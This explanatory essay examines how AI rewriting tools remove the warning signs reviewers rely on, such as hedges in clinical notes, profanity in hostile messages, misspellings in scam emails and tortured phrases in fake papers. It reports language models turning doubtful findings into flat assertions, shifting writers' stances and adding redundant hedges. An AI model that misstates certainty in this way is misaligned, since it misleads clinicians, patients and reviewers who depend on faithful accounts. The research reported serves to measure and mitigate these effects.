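# How AI rewriting removes the signs reviewers use to catch error, bias and bad intent

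## What a warning sign is and how a rewrite can remove it

People who check written work, such as senior doctors, journal editors and programmers approving a colleague's code, rarely have time to verify all of it, so they look closely at the places where something seems off. AI writing tools now rewrite much of this material before anyone checks it, and they are best at fixing the things that seem off. Reviewers sometimes miss more errors, bias and bad intent as a result, but in other cases the rewrite does no harm or even helps.

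In an invented example, a junior doctor writes, "Poor film, pt rotated. Possible pneumonia R base?? Starting abx." The patient was lying at an angle, and the shadow at the base of the right lung may be nothing. The doctor asks a chatbot to tidy the note and gets back, "Chest X-ray shows pneumonia at the base of the right lung. Starting antibiotics." The new note reads better, but a consultant skimming forty notes no longer has any reason to stop at this one, even though the diagnosis still rests on one bad X-ray. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) gives the change from "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" as its example of this problem. The three language models tested kept the original degree of certainty less than half the time when given a plain request.

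### Terms

The question marks, the word "possible" and the complaint about the film are all warning signs. A warning sign is a surface feature of a text, a program or written-out reasoning that turns up more often when something is wrong with it. It doesn't have to be reliable. Plenty of sound notes contain "possible", a hedge (a word or phrase that marks doubt), and a careful doctor may hedge more than a careless one. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, a public notice from December 2024, uses the phrase in the same sense when it describes how AI tools can correct the human errors that would otherwise reveal a fraud.

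A reviewer is whoever checks the work, whether a person or an AI model.

Polishing means rewriting a text to make it more correct, fluent or professional while trying to keep its content. Paraphrasing restates the content in other words without trying to improve the style; translating a message into German and back is a crude way to do it. Standardizing puts different texts into a common form, as when a hospital fits every discharge letter to the same template. These kinds of rewriting do different damage. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) found that polishing could remove much of the evidence of a writer's hostility, while translating into German and back left most of it in place.

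### How much text AI now rewrites

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 show signs of AI assistance, as do 77% of those from 2025 as a whole. They count words that language models overuse. On the trend from before 2023, the word "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts that December, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every abstract edited or written with AI contained "these", AI must have been used on (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%, of abstracts to produce that gap. Counting larger sets of words raises this minimum. The estimate treats a paper with one reworded paragraph the same as one drafted entirely by a chatbot, and it depends on a straight-line forecast of how scientists would have written without AI. Use is heaviest in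 the Discussion, where authors interpret their results. An estimated 68% of short samples from that section show signs of AI assistance, compared with 32% from the Methods.

The figures for writing outside science are older and lower. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that by late 2024, roughly 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial firms and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases was AI-assisted. Much of the demand is for rewriting. About two-thirds of work-related writing requests to ChatGPT involve existing text, according to a summary by the Harvard institute D3 of *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers use AI too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 21% of the peer reviews at a leading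 machine-learning conference were AI-written or heavily AI-edited.

### When a rewrite makes review worse

None of this is a problem by itself. A rewrite harms review only if three things all hold:

1. The fault leaves a mark on the surface.
2. The rewrite removes the mark but not the fault.
3. The reviewer was relying on the mark.

Each of these can fail. A researcher who invents a number and types it into a table leaves no sign in the text for a rewrite to remove. A rewrite may also fix the fault along with the sign, as when a tool corrects a sum that doesn't add up, and then the sign should disappear. And a reviewer who redoes every calculation from the raw data doesn't rely on how the prose sounds.

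A rewrite can also introduce an error. One student essay that Abdulhai and colleagues studied ended by arguing that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. A language model instructed to fix only the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the paragraph has cleaner English but now contradicts itself.

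Psychologists have a standard picture of judgment that fits these conditions, the lens model, which they owe to Egon Brunswik. The judge can't see the thing itself (whether the patient has the disease, whether the borrower will repay) and has to infer it from cues. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, sums up how this goes wrong: either valid cues are missing, or they are there and the judge ignores or misuses them. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, set out the usual equation, which in words runs:

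accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency + remainder

Accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Predictability is how well the cues together track the truth. Consistency is how steadily the judge responds to the same cues. Knowledge is how closely the judge's way of combining the cues matches the way that predicts the truth. The remainder is usually small. A rewrite that deletes valid cues lowers predictability. Because predictability is multiplied by consistency and knowledge, the loss is larger for a good judge than for a bad one, and a judge who doesn't know which cues matter loses nothing.

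Some such judges are experts. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, managers and sales staff forecast advertising sales for *Time* magazine, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.75 with the real figures. But when three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, their ratings had a correlation of −0.001 with the number of months the patients went on to live, so blurring the slides could hardly have made the ratings worse at predicting survival.

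Reviewers may pay attention to a mark even if it isn't useful evidence. For instance, people trying to spot AI-written text treat first-person pronouns and personal stories as signs of a human author, but Laubrock counts these among the plausible cues that turn out to be unreliable. AI reviewers can also fail to use good evidence. Laubrock studied six open-weight language models and their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal states could distinguish human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers could not, and often ranked the texts backwards.

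### A worked example

In this invented example, a reviewer receives 100 documents, of which 20 are flawed and 80 are sound. Some mark, such as an oddly vague sentence about method, appears in 60% of the flawed documents and 20% of the sound ones. That makes 0.6 × 20 = 12 flawed documents with the mark and 0.2 × 80 = 16 sound ones. So 12 of the 28 marked documents are flawed (43%), compared with 8 of the 72 unmarked ones (11%). The mark is a mediocre guide but well worth having, because a reviewer who opens only the 28 marked documents sees 12 of the 20 flawed ones.

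Now the writers polish, and polishing erases 80% of the marks, from flawed and sound documents alike, without touching the flaws.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, before polishing | 12 | 16 | 28 | 43% |
| Unmarked, before polishing | 8 | 64 | 72 | 11% |
| Marked, after polishing | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 43% |
| Unmarked, after polishing | 17.6 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 19% |

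An unmarked document now has a 17.6 / 94.4, or about 19%, chance of being flawed, compared with 20% for the whole pile. The lack of a mark, which used to be mildly reassuring, is now almost no evidence that a document is sound. A reviewer who opens only marked documents sees, on average, 2.4 of the 20 flawed ones.

Reviewers may find this hard to notice. Marked documents still turn out to be flawed 43% of the time, so a reviewer who tracks their hit rate sees no change. They see fewer marked documents, but that looks like the writers have improved. Spending the saved time on random checks helps only a little. If the reviewer still opens 28 documents, the 5.6 marked ones and 22.4 drawn at random from the rest, they can expect to catch 2.4 + 22.4 × 0.186, or about 6.6 flawed documents, compared with 12 before.

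### Noise or information

The example assumes that polishing removes marks from flawed and sound documents at the same rate. If it removes them mainly from sound documents, it can make the mark a more reliable sign of a flaw. Suppose the tool erases 80% of the marks in sound documents and none in the flawed ones. Then 12 flawed and 3.2 sound documents carry the mark, and a marked document is flawed with probability 12 / 15.2, or 79%. The reviewer finds the same 12 flawed documents by opening about 15 instead of 28.

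Something like this could happen in scientific publishing. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025, AI was used in 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of papers from everywhere else. Much of what the tools remove is presumably traces of the author's first language, which aren't evidence of whether the experiment was any good. But a tool can't always remove these traces without also removing useful warning signs. Chen and Chen point out that carelessness and hostility appear in the same forms, such as repeated punctuation and swearing, and a tool given only the message can't distinguish the two when it deletes them.

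Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) directly tested the same two possibilities in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*. What they call the clarity view is that good writing helps employers see what a candidate can do. The signaling view is that good writing is evidence of ability, so giving jobseekers writing help removes that evidence and leaves employers disappointed with the people they hire. In the summer of 2021, they randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers on an online labor market a tool that underlined errors and suggested fixes. Employers hired the people with the tool 8% more often and afterwards rated them 8.84 out of 10, against 8.835 for the others. This result favors the clarity view, at least for a tool that corrects a writer's sentences one at a time, which is a smaller intervention than a chatbot that replaces the whole text.

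The signaling view rests on the idea of a costly signal, a feature that is informative because weak candidates find it harder to produce than strong ones. The economist Michael Spence gave the classic model in 1973, with education as the signal. Suppose an employer pays 2 to people with a credential and 1 to people without, and getting the credential takes effort equivalent to 1.5 in pay for a weak candidate and 0.75 for a strong one. The credential raises pay by 1, so only strong candidates get it, and the employer can tell the two apart. If a new tool reduces the weak candidate's effort to 0.75 as well, everyone gets the credential and the employer learns nothing from it. This seems to have partly happened to cover letters on Freelancer, a marketplace for short-term jobs. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that after an AI writing tool arrived, employers gave cover letters less weight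 and looked harder at past work on the platform.

### Shift and collapse

Reviewers can sometimes recover the information a rewrite removes. Suppose a hospital's tool turns every "possible pneumonia" into "findings consistent with pneumonia" and never uses that phrase for anything else. Once a consultant has learned this, they can still tell what the original said. Chen and Chen call such a change a shift: the wording is different, but a reader used to polished text can learn to correct for it. Now suppose the tool writes "pneumonia" both for a patient who possibly has it and for one who certainly does. This is a collapse, in which different originals become nearly the same text and even an experienced reader can't tell them apart from the text alone.

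Chen and Chen had a small language model polish two online comments, one mildly dismissive and one openly hostile. The model changed "Some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". After polishing, the dismissive comment's automated toxicity score fell from 0.33 to 0.04, and the hostile comment's fell from 0.93 to 0.01, below the dismissive one's.

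To measure how much of the loss was shift, they retrained the automated reader on polished messages, using human ratings of the originals as the right answers. They counted whatever the retrained reader recovered as shift and the rest as collapse. Retraining recovered 39% of what the reader had lost on toxicity under the polisher that rewrote most heavily. The remaining 61% probably overestimates the true collapse, since a stronger reader, or one with more examples, might recover more. A human reviewer, though, will usually do worse than the retrained program, which learned from thousands of polished messages with the right answers attached. The consultant with forty notes, for example, sees only the polished versions and may never learn which diagnoses were guesses.

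## What rewriting does to expressions of doubt and to the writer's position

A hedge shows the reader where the evidence is weak. In medicine it also affects what doctors do next, since a "possible" diagnosis may lead to another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment.

Writers sometimes hedge for reasons other than the strength of the evidence. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which clinicians said that phrases such as "low suspicion" may also protect them legally. A hedge can still be a useful warning sign even if it isn't a reliable one.

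### Lost doubt in clinical notes

To measure how much doubt survives a rewrite, Du and colleagues collected 1,200 hospital documents, 200 each of six types, and marked 9,184 phrases that express how sure the writer is about some finding. They sorted the phrases into five levels:

1. Certainly absent ("no evidence of")
2. Probably present ("likely")
3. Possibly present ("cannot exclude")
4. Undetermined ("unclear")
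5. Not asserted, only under investigation ("rule out")

They asked three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) to do two separate tasks with the documents, summarizing them for the next clinician and rewriting them in plain language for the patient. Each task had a plain prompt and a guarded prompt, which also told the model to add nothing and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

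The two main measures cover only the findings that still appear in the rewrite. The uncertainty retained rate is the share of those findings that keep their original level of uncertainty. The certainty assertion rate is the share that lose the marked hedge entirely and become flat assertions. Suppose a note has ten hedged findings and the summary mentions six of them, two with the original degree of doubt, three as plain fact and one with a weaker hedge. Both rates leave out the four missing findings, so the retained rate is 2/6, or 33%, and the assertion rate is 3/6, or 50%.

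The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the three models.

| Task and prompt | Findings still mentioned | Uncertainty retained | Flat assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, plain | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, guarded | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, plain | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, guarded | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The errors almost all go one way. The models made a finding sound less certain only about 1% to 2% of the time.

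A standard quality check would barely detect these changes. On BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, the patient versions that retained the least uncertainty (34%) scored 82%, while the summaries that retained the most (63%) scored 86%. The models do seem able to recognize doubt. When the researchers showed 500 of the marked phrases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked for the level of uncertainty in each, it was right 78% of the time. Du and colleagues suspect that the model recognizes uncertainty but gives it low priority when producing brief, fluent text.

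### How large the loss is

These figures probably overstate the problem. Du and colleagues found the phrases with fixed rules, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds who checked a sample of 891 judged 82% correct on average. About a third of the phrases are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", where the writer isn't in doubt. The researchers' list of negations includes "no" and "absent" but not "did not show". If they scored the rewrites with the same list, a letter telling a patient that the X-ray did not show pneumonia would count as an error, even though it is faithful to the original. That would most lower the scores of the patient versions, which scored worst.

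Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, used an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, instead of a word list. The judge compared each original with its rewrite, without being told which was which, and chose the one that sounded more certain. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. People disagree a lot about such comparisons, so the researchers also collected judgments from 129 people on 240 pairs. The AI judge's correlation with the consensus was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average person.

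Given single sentences from radiology reports, the models typically made 25% to 30% of the uncertain ones more certain, and most of the models made fewer than 16% of the certain ones less certain. Du and colleagues found a shift in the same direction, but these results suggest a smaller loss of doubt. The consultant with forty notes would still see several guesses presented as facts if many of those notes were uncertain.

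Stronger models do somewhat better, but not reliably. When Belem and colleagues had larger models paraphrase the radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each changed the certainty of about 19% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27%. Most of these changes increased the certainty. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, changed the fewest, at 11%, but it was also the judge.

The loss can also build up with each rewrite. A clinical note may pass through a dictation tool, a summarizer and a letter-writing tool before anyone acts on it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one pass to 40% after five. With sentences from scientific papers, nearly all of the change came in the first pass. Radiology sentences contain about three times as many hedges per word, so later passes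 may have more left to remove.

Nobody has established why models do this. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between whether a model agrees with a claim and whether it strengthens that claim. Models may instead have learned the habits of confident genres such as science journalism, or training on human ratings may have taught them that people prefer decisive answers. The study tested neither explanation.

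### Summarizing, simplifying and polishing

A summary has to be short, and hedges make it longer. Summaries often omit the whole finding as well as the hedge. With plain prompts, the summaries that Du and colleagues tested left out almost half of the marked findings. Summaries also lose the phrases that limit a result to the people or conditions a study covered. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B contained broader conclusions than the original in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones. These models are now old, and the newest ones may do better.

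Simplifying poses a different problem because many hedges are jargon. "Cannot exclude pulmonary embolism" means little to most patients, so the model has to find an everyday equivalent or drop the doubt. Mistakes here are also the hardest to catch, because patients usually can't check the evidence. But it isn't clear that simplifying does more damage than other rewriting. Du and colleagues found that it retained less uncertainty than summarizing did, while in Belem and colleagues' study, four of the five main models changed certainty less often when simplifying radiology sentences than when paraphrasing them.

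The requested genre also affects how certain a rewrite sounds. When asked to rewrite scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model changed the certainty of about 75% of the findings, often with openings such as "Scientists have discovered". By the same measure, news stories that people wrote about these findings changed it in 24% of cases. The comparison is loose because the journalists had more context and other goals.

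Polishing gives a model no such reason to remove doubt, because a polished sentence can be as long, as technical and as tentative as the original. The best evidence on the strongest models is fairly reassuring. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to polish 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The models softened 3% to 11% of the claims in those paragraphs and retracted almost none.

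However, this test measured added doubt. The published rates cover claims that a model softened or retracted, so they wouldn't include a change from "may improve" to "improves". The closest evidence on whether stronger models delete hedges is the paraphrasing test by Belem and colleagues, but a paraphrase changes more of the wording than a light polish has to. The junior doctor who asks a current chatbot to tidy a note probably runs a smaller risk than the clinical figures suggest, but nobody seems to have measured how much smaller.

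### When a rewrite adds doubt

Small changes in the request can make models weaken claims instead of strengthening them. When Liao and colleagues asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, the same six models softened 15% to 33% of the claims. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 6% outright, and it did much the same when asked only for scientific accuracy. The effect was stronger when a model first wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph to answer it. One sentence that said a network had better stability became "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

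Some of this caution improves the papers. Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's treatment of 58 claims with the full papers. They agreed that 28 of its changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, and every change to a claim they both found overstated or contradicted was warranted. The extra qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 from three models and agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

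Adding redundant hedges also makes hedging a weaker warning sign. In the earlier example, a marked document had a 43% chance of being flawed. If a tool puts the mark in all 100 documents, that chance falls to 20%, the same as for the whole pile. A referee who sees "do not by themselves establish" in every paragraph will reasonably stop paying attention to the phrase, even where it matters.

People who know the case can put justified doubt back. Zhou and colleagues compared 62,811 pairs of sections from clinical notes, each pair consisting of an AI draft based on a doctor-patient conversation and the version the clinician signed. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedges where there had been none in 4,803 sections and removed every hedge in 3,135. Their most common substitution was to replace "likely" with "possibly".

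This suggests that the drafts often sounded too certain to the clinicians, but the drafts came from conversations, so a rewrite hadn't necessarily deleted the missing hedges. The comparison also leaves out 216,199 draft sentences that the clinicians deleted or replaced entirely. These clinicians had seen the patient, so they could make corrections that a colleague reading the note a month later could not.

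### Telling the model to keep the doubt

The obvious fix is to ask the model to keep the hedges. The guarded prompts that Du and colleagues used raised the retained rate by 7 to 19 percentage points, with the larger gains in summaries. Part of this gain may have nothing to do with hedges, because the guarded prompt also told the model to preserve the original level of detail. Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries, for example, mentioned 68% of the findings under the guarded prompt and 55% under the plain one.

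Belem and colleagues tested the instructions by adding them one at a time, using scientific sentences and averaging over five models. Telling the models to keep the meaning, and then also not to invent anything, reduced the number of changes, but the changes still tended to increase certainty. Telling them to preserve certainty as well made increases and decreases about equally common. With all three instructions, the share of paraphrases that changed the original's certainty fell from 51% to 40% for scientific sentences and from 64% to 42% for news rewrites.

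So about four in ten rewrites still misstated how sure the original was, but now some overstated it and others understated it. This is an improvement for someone who combines many findings, because the errors partly cancel. It helps much less for someone reading a single note. A reader who knows that a tool usually overstates certainty can discount everything it writes, but if the tool overstates the certainty of one diagnosis and understates that of the next, the reader doesn't know which way to correct.

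### The writer's position

Readers also want to know the writer's position and reasons. An openly one-sided essay gives a reviewer more cause to look for omitted evidence than an essay with a balanced tone does, whether or not the writer of the balanced essay considered both sides.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of the 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27, the heavy users, relied on it for much of the text. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among the heavy users than among those who wrote without AI. Heavy users also said their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the essays as the others were.

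The trial doesn't show that AI caused the whole difference. The researchers randomized access to the tool, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and those with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let it write the essay. The heavy users also had a model draft for them, which can obscure a writer's opinion more than polishing a finished text does.

The second part of the study, which was closer to polishing, used 86 student essays about self-driving cars written before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised each draft in response to comments from human experts. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model with five kinds of request: general revision, minimal edits, grammar only, completing the essay and expanding it. To measure changes in meaning, they used a program that turns each essay into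 a list of numbers, so that essays with similar content end up close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

Abdulhai and colleagues stress that this happened even with minimal and grammar-only requests, but their "minimal" prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. The grammar-only prompt is a better test, and it produced much smaller changes. Without the expert comments, GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.051 under the grammar-only prompt, compared with 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt.

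The main results also come from runs in which the models saw the experts' comments, many of which were about the argument. As measured by a second program, GPT-5 mini's grammar-only edits shifted meaning roughly three times as much with those comments as without them (0.042 versus 0.013). The comments may have contributed to the edit that dropped "perhaps" from the essay about whether America is ready for self-driving cars. Without comments, a request to fix grammar seems to change meaning only slightly on average, although an occasional edit could still reverse it.

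The edits didn't make these essays neutral, either. In an introduction, one student listed several objections to self-driving cars, granted that both sides had valid points and then supported the technology. GPT-5 mini removed the list, and the only concession in its version was that the technology was imperfect and would need development and regulation. Perhaps models move a text toward the position they would usually take, though two topics aren't enough to tell. On money and happiness, that position might be "it depends", and on a new technology it might be mild approval.

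Newer models still change how writers present themselves. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three used fewer first-person pronouns and contractions than the original writers. They also replaced words that link causes to effects with more abstract statements. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but didn't alter their direction. Here too, a standard similarity score stayed high, at 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1.

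These changes matter when someone has to check an account. Suppose a witness writes, "I knew it was him because he had the same jacket," and a chatbot rewrites this as "Recognition was immediate." An investigator who reads the first version will ask how common the jacket is.

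## What rewriting does to signs of hostility, fraud and prejudice

People usually want readers to notice their hedges, but often don't want them to notice anger, plagiarism or prejudice in how they rate a colleague. A tool that removes the evidence helps them hide it. The tool may also remove the evidence when the writer wasn't trying to hide anything, because swearing and clumsy phrasing look like faults of style.

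### How much hostility survives a polish

In the study's setup, a sender writes a message, a polisher rewrites it, and a receiver reads the result and estimates how hostile, rude or upset the sender was. Chen and Chen used 33,841 short English texts, such as tweets, online comments and reactions to the news, which human readers had already labeled for signals such as toxicity, politeness and distress. They treated these labels for the original messages as the correct answers.

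Four small open-weight models did the polishing, and the main request was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." For comparison, the researchers also translated every message into German and back. The main receiver was a program that they had trained to predict the human ratings from unpolished messages. They called the share of a signal that survives its retention:

retention = (correlation of the receiver's readings with the human ratings, polished messages) / (the same correlation, original messages)

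For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 on the original messages and 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B polished them, so it retained 42% of its original value. Retention was 94% with Qwen3-14B and 92% with translation into German and back.

Models that changed more words also removed more of the signals. Qwen3-14B changed 10% of the words and Llama-3.1-8B changed 36%. Across all models and requests, each 10% of words changed removed, on average, about 9.7 percentage points of the toxicity signal and 7.8 points of the politeness signal, but less than one point for irony, empathy or topic. The loss also depends on which words a tool changes. Translation changed 21% of the words and retained 92% of the toxicity signal, while Qwen2.5-7B changed 25% and retained 76%.

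Chen and Chen split the variation in the toxicity readings into a part that followed the human ratings and a part that didn't. Rewriting with Llama-3.1-8B removed 95% of the part that followed the ratings and 11% of the rest. This is nearly the reverse of the hopeful case described earlier, in which polishing removes noise and leaves the warning sign in place.

### Why swearing and punctuation carry the loss

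Llama-3.1-8B deleted repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that contained it and profanity from 82%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%. Profanity alone had a correlation of 0.46 with the toxicity ratings, so removing it was bound to make toxicity harder to detect. Qwen3-14B removed profanity from just 26% of messages, which helps explain why its rewrites hid so little of the toxicity.

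Most of the signs that rewriting removes come from the most toxic messages, since mild ones have few to delete. After Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, the receiver's toxicity readings fell by 1.88 standard deviations for the most toxic fifth and by 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. After polishing, the most toxic messages scored lower, on average, than unpolished messages from anywhere in the top 80% of the scale.

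Distress followed a different pattern. Polishing made nearly everyone sound more upset, but it raised apparent distress by 0.61 standard deviations in the calmest messages and by only 0.27 in the most distressed. A helpline that answers the most desperate messages first would see more apparent distress and find it harder to rank the messages.

The wording of the request makes a large difference:

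| Request | Qwen3-14B: words changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity retained | Llama-3.1-8B: words changed | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only the grammar | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish, but preserve the tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Polish | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| Make it more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

Qwen3-14B preserved the tone by barely polishing the text. Llama-3.1-8B changed as many words as before but kept more of the hostility. The last row is probably the most worrying for workplaces, where "make this more professional" is an obvious request. Even the gentler model removed 40% of the toxicity signal when given that prompt.

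### Whether readers can adapt

The retraining test described earlier suggests that moderators would only partly adapt to polished hostility. Retraining raised the toxicity correlation under Llama-3.1-8B from 0.345 to 0.533. The original was 0.830, so retraining recovered 39% of the loss. For politeness, it recovered 54%.

The study also tested a second receiver, Qwen3-14B, which had no special training for the task. This makes it the study's closest match to a human moderator, who won't have had such training either. Its correlation with the toxicity ratings fell from 0.52 to 0.19 after the messages were polished. Telling the model that an AI tool had polished the message, and asking it what the original writer felt, raised the correlation only to 0.21.

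The exact split between shift and collapse is uncertain, however. The researchers trained each receiver only once, and in one case retraining lowered the score. On messages translated into German and back, the correlation for emotional intensity fell from 0.717 with the original receiver to 0.680 with the retrained one. The retrained score therefore can't be the true upper limit for that text, since the original receiver had already exceeded it.

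### When half the senders polish

Chen and Chen also simulated a moderator who ranks a pool of senders by toxicity and reviews the top tenth. They had a random half of the senders polish their messages with Llama-3.1-8B. Among the senders who were truly the most hostile, the moderator found 73% of those who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished.

A platform could easily overlook this. The standard quality score for such a ranking, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.89 to 0.85, because the hostile senders who hadn't polished their messages still filled the top of the list. When everyone polished, the score fell to 0.68.

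Real pools of messages will look different. Hostile people may rarely polish their messages with AI, or they may do so more than others if they expect a moderator to read them. AI use also varies a lot between platforms. Chen and Chen cite estimates that about 38% of posts on Medium and Quora show signs of AI assistance, compared with under 3% on Reddit.

All these figures come from small open-weight models, each polishing English messages one at a time. The strongest current models may remove less hostility, as Qwen3-14B did, but nobody has shown this. The receivers were also programs, so the results are directly relevant to automated moderation. No human read the polished messages, and people may notice contempt that a program misses.

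The human ratings are also limited because they record how toxic the original message sounded, not what the sender felt or planned to do. If the insult itself is the harm, a polisher that deletes it removes the harm along with the sign. But suppose a man repeatedly messages his former partner and she shows the messages to the police. If a polisher had made them polite, they might worry an officer less even though the man was just as dangerous.

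### Spelling mistakes in scam emails

For years, people learned to spot scam emails by their bad spelling. Official advice, like the FBI notice mentioned earlier, now takes account of AI. *AI-Powered Phishing Threats* (2026), from the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus, tells readers that bad grammar and spelling are "no longer reliable indicators" and that they should check the sender's address and any warning that the email came from outside the organization. According to Security Blogs (2026), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre points to appeals to authority, urgency, emotion, scarcity and current events as signs of a scam.

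This advice shifts attention from the email's wording to the sender's request. A rewrite can make a request for a password sound courteous, but it can't remove the request without ending the scam. An accountant who phones a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details doesn't need spelling mistakes to detect a fraud.

The newer signs, urgency and a sender in authority, are also weak, since plenty of honest emails have them. AI tools may sometimes make these signs more visible, as CU Anschutz notes that the tools can make scam messages feel more urgent and more personal. Such warnings don't measure how many more people fall for a scam once its spelling is correct. Honest senders now correct their emails with AI too, so it's unclear whether an email full of mistakes is more or less suspicious than it was five years ago.

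### Odd synonyms in fake papers

In scientific publishing, cruder rewriting tools helped expose fraud. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) describes papers in which strange synonyms had replaced standard technical terms. "Artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness", "signal to noise" became "flag to clamor" and "ant colony" became "subterranean insect settlement". People had disguised copied text so that plagiarism software wouldn't match it to the original, but this left phrases that no expert in the field would use, which human readers could spot much more easily than the copying.

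In May 2021, Cabanac and colleagues searched the literature for 30 of these phrases. They found the most matches in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, so they examined that journal more closely. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021. Some papers cited literature that didn't exist or reused images without credit. This evidence didn't depend on the odd synonyms, but the researchers found it because the synonyms led them to the journal.

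A single phrase proves little, since an author sometimes does mean "enormous information". Cabanac built the Problematic Paper Screener to search for these phrases automatically. According to the screener's own page, IRIT's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, it lists papers that contain at least five of them or one obvious case. That is about 3% of the papers in which it finds any.

The 2021 paper suggested that advanced language models might have produced the phrases, but Cabanac has since attributed them to an older technology. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* describes a heart-imaging paper that the publisher Sage retracted in October 2025. Sage said in its notice that tortured phrases can indicate the use of a large language model. Cabanac objected that they come from "text spinners", websites that swap words using a thesaurus.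 He had reproduced the phrases with a spinner but not with language models, and the heart-imaging paper was older than ChatGPT. Sage corrected the notice.

If Cabanac is right, a plagiarist who switches from a spinner to a chatbot will stop producing tortured phrases, though the text will be no more original. The phrases should then become rarer, but the evidence that this is happening is patchy. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises*, found that the share of journal articles containing them rose from 2016 and then dropped in 2022. They suggest that publishers had started screening for the phrases or that paper mills, which sell fake papers, had reacted to being caught. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so chatbots can't explain much of that drop.

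Later figures are mostly running totals, which can't fall much even if the practice has stopped. Cabanac (2025), in *Problematic Paper Screener*, reported nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases. An analysis for the Peer Review Congress later that year found 20,066 flagged articles, some of which may be false positives. Clausse, Badalova and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*, describe the phrases as "increasingly polluting the scientific literature", but they looked for cases in new fields and didn't measure a trend.

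Publishers are also still retracting papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers, one of which used "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" for smart grids and smart homes. But retractions take so long that they are weak evidence of current practice. The heart-imaging paper came out in February 2022, Cabanac flagged it in March 2025, and Sage took another seven months to retract it.

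### Newer signs of fake papers

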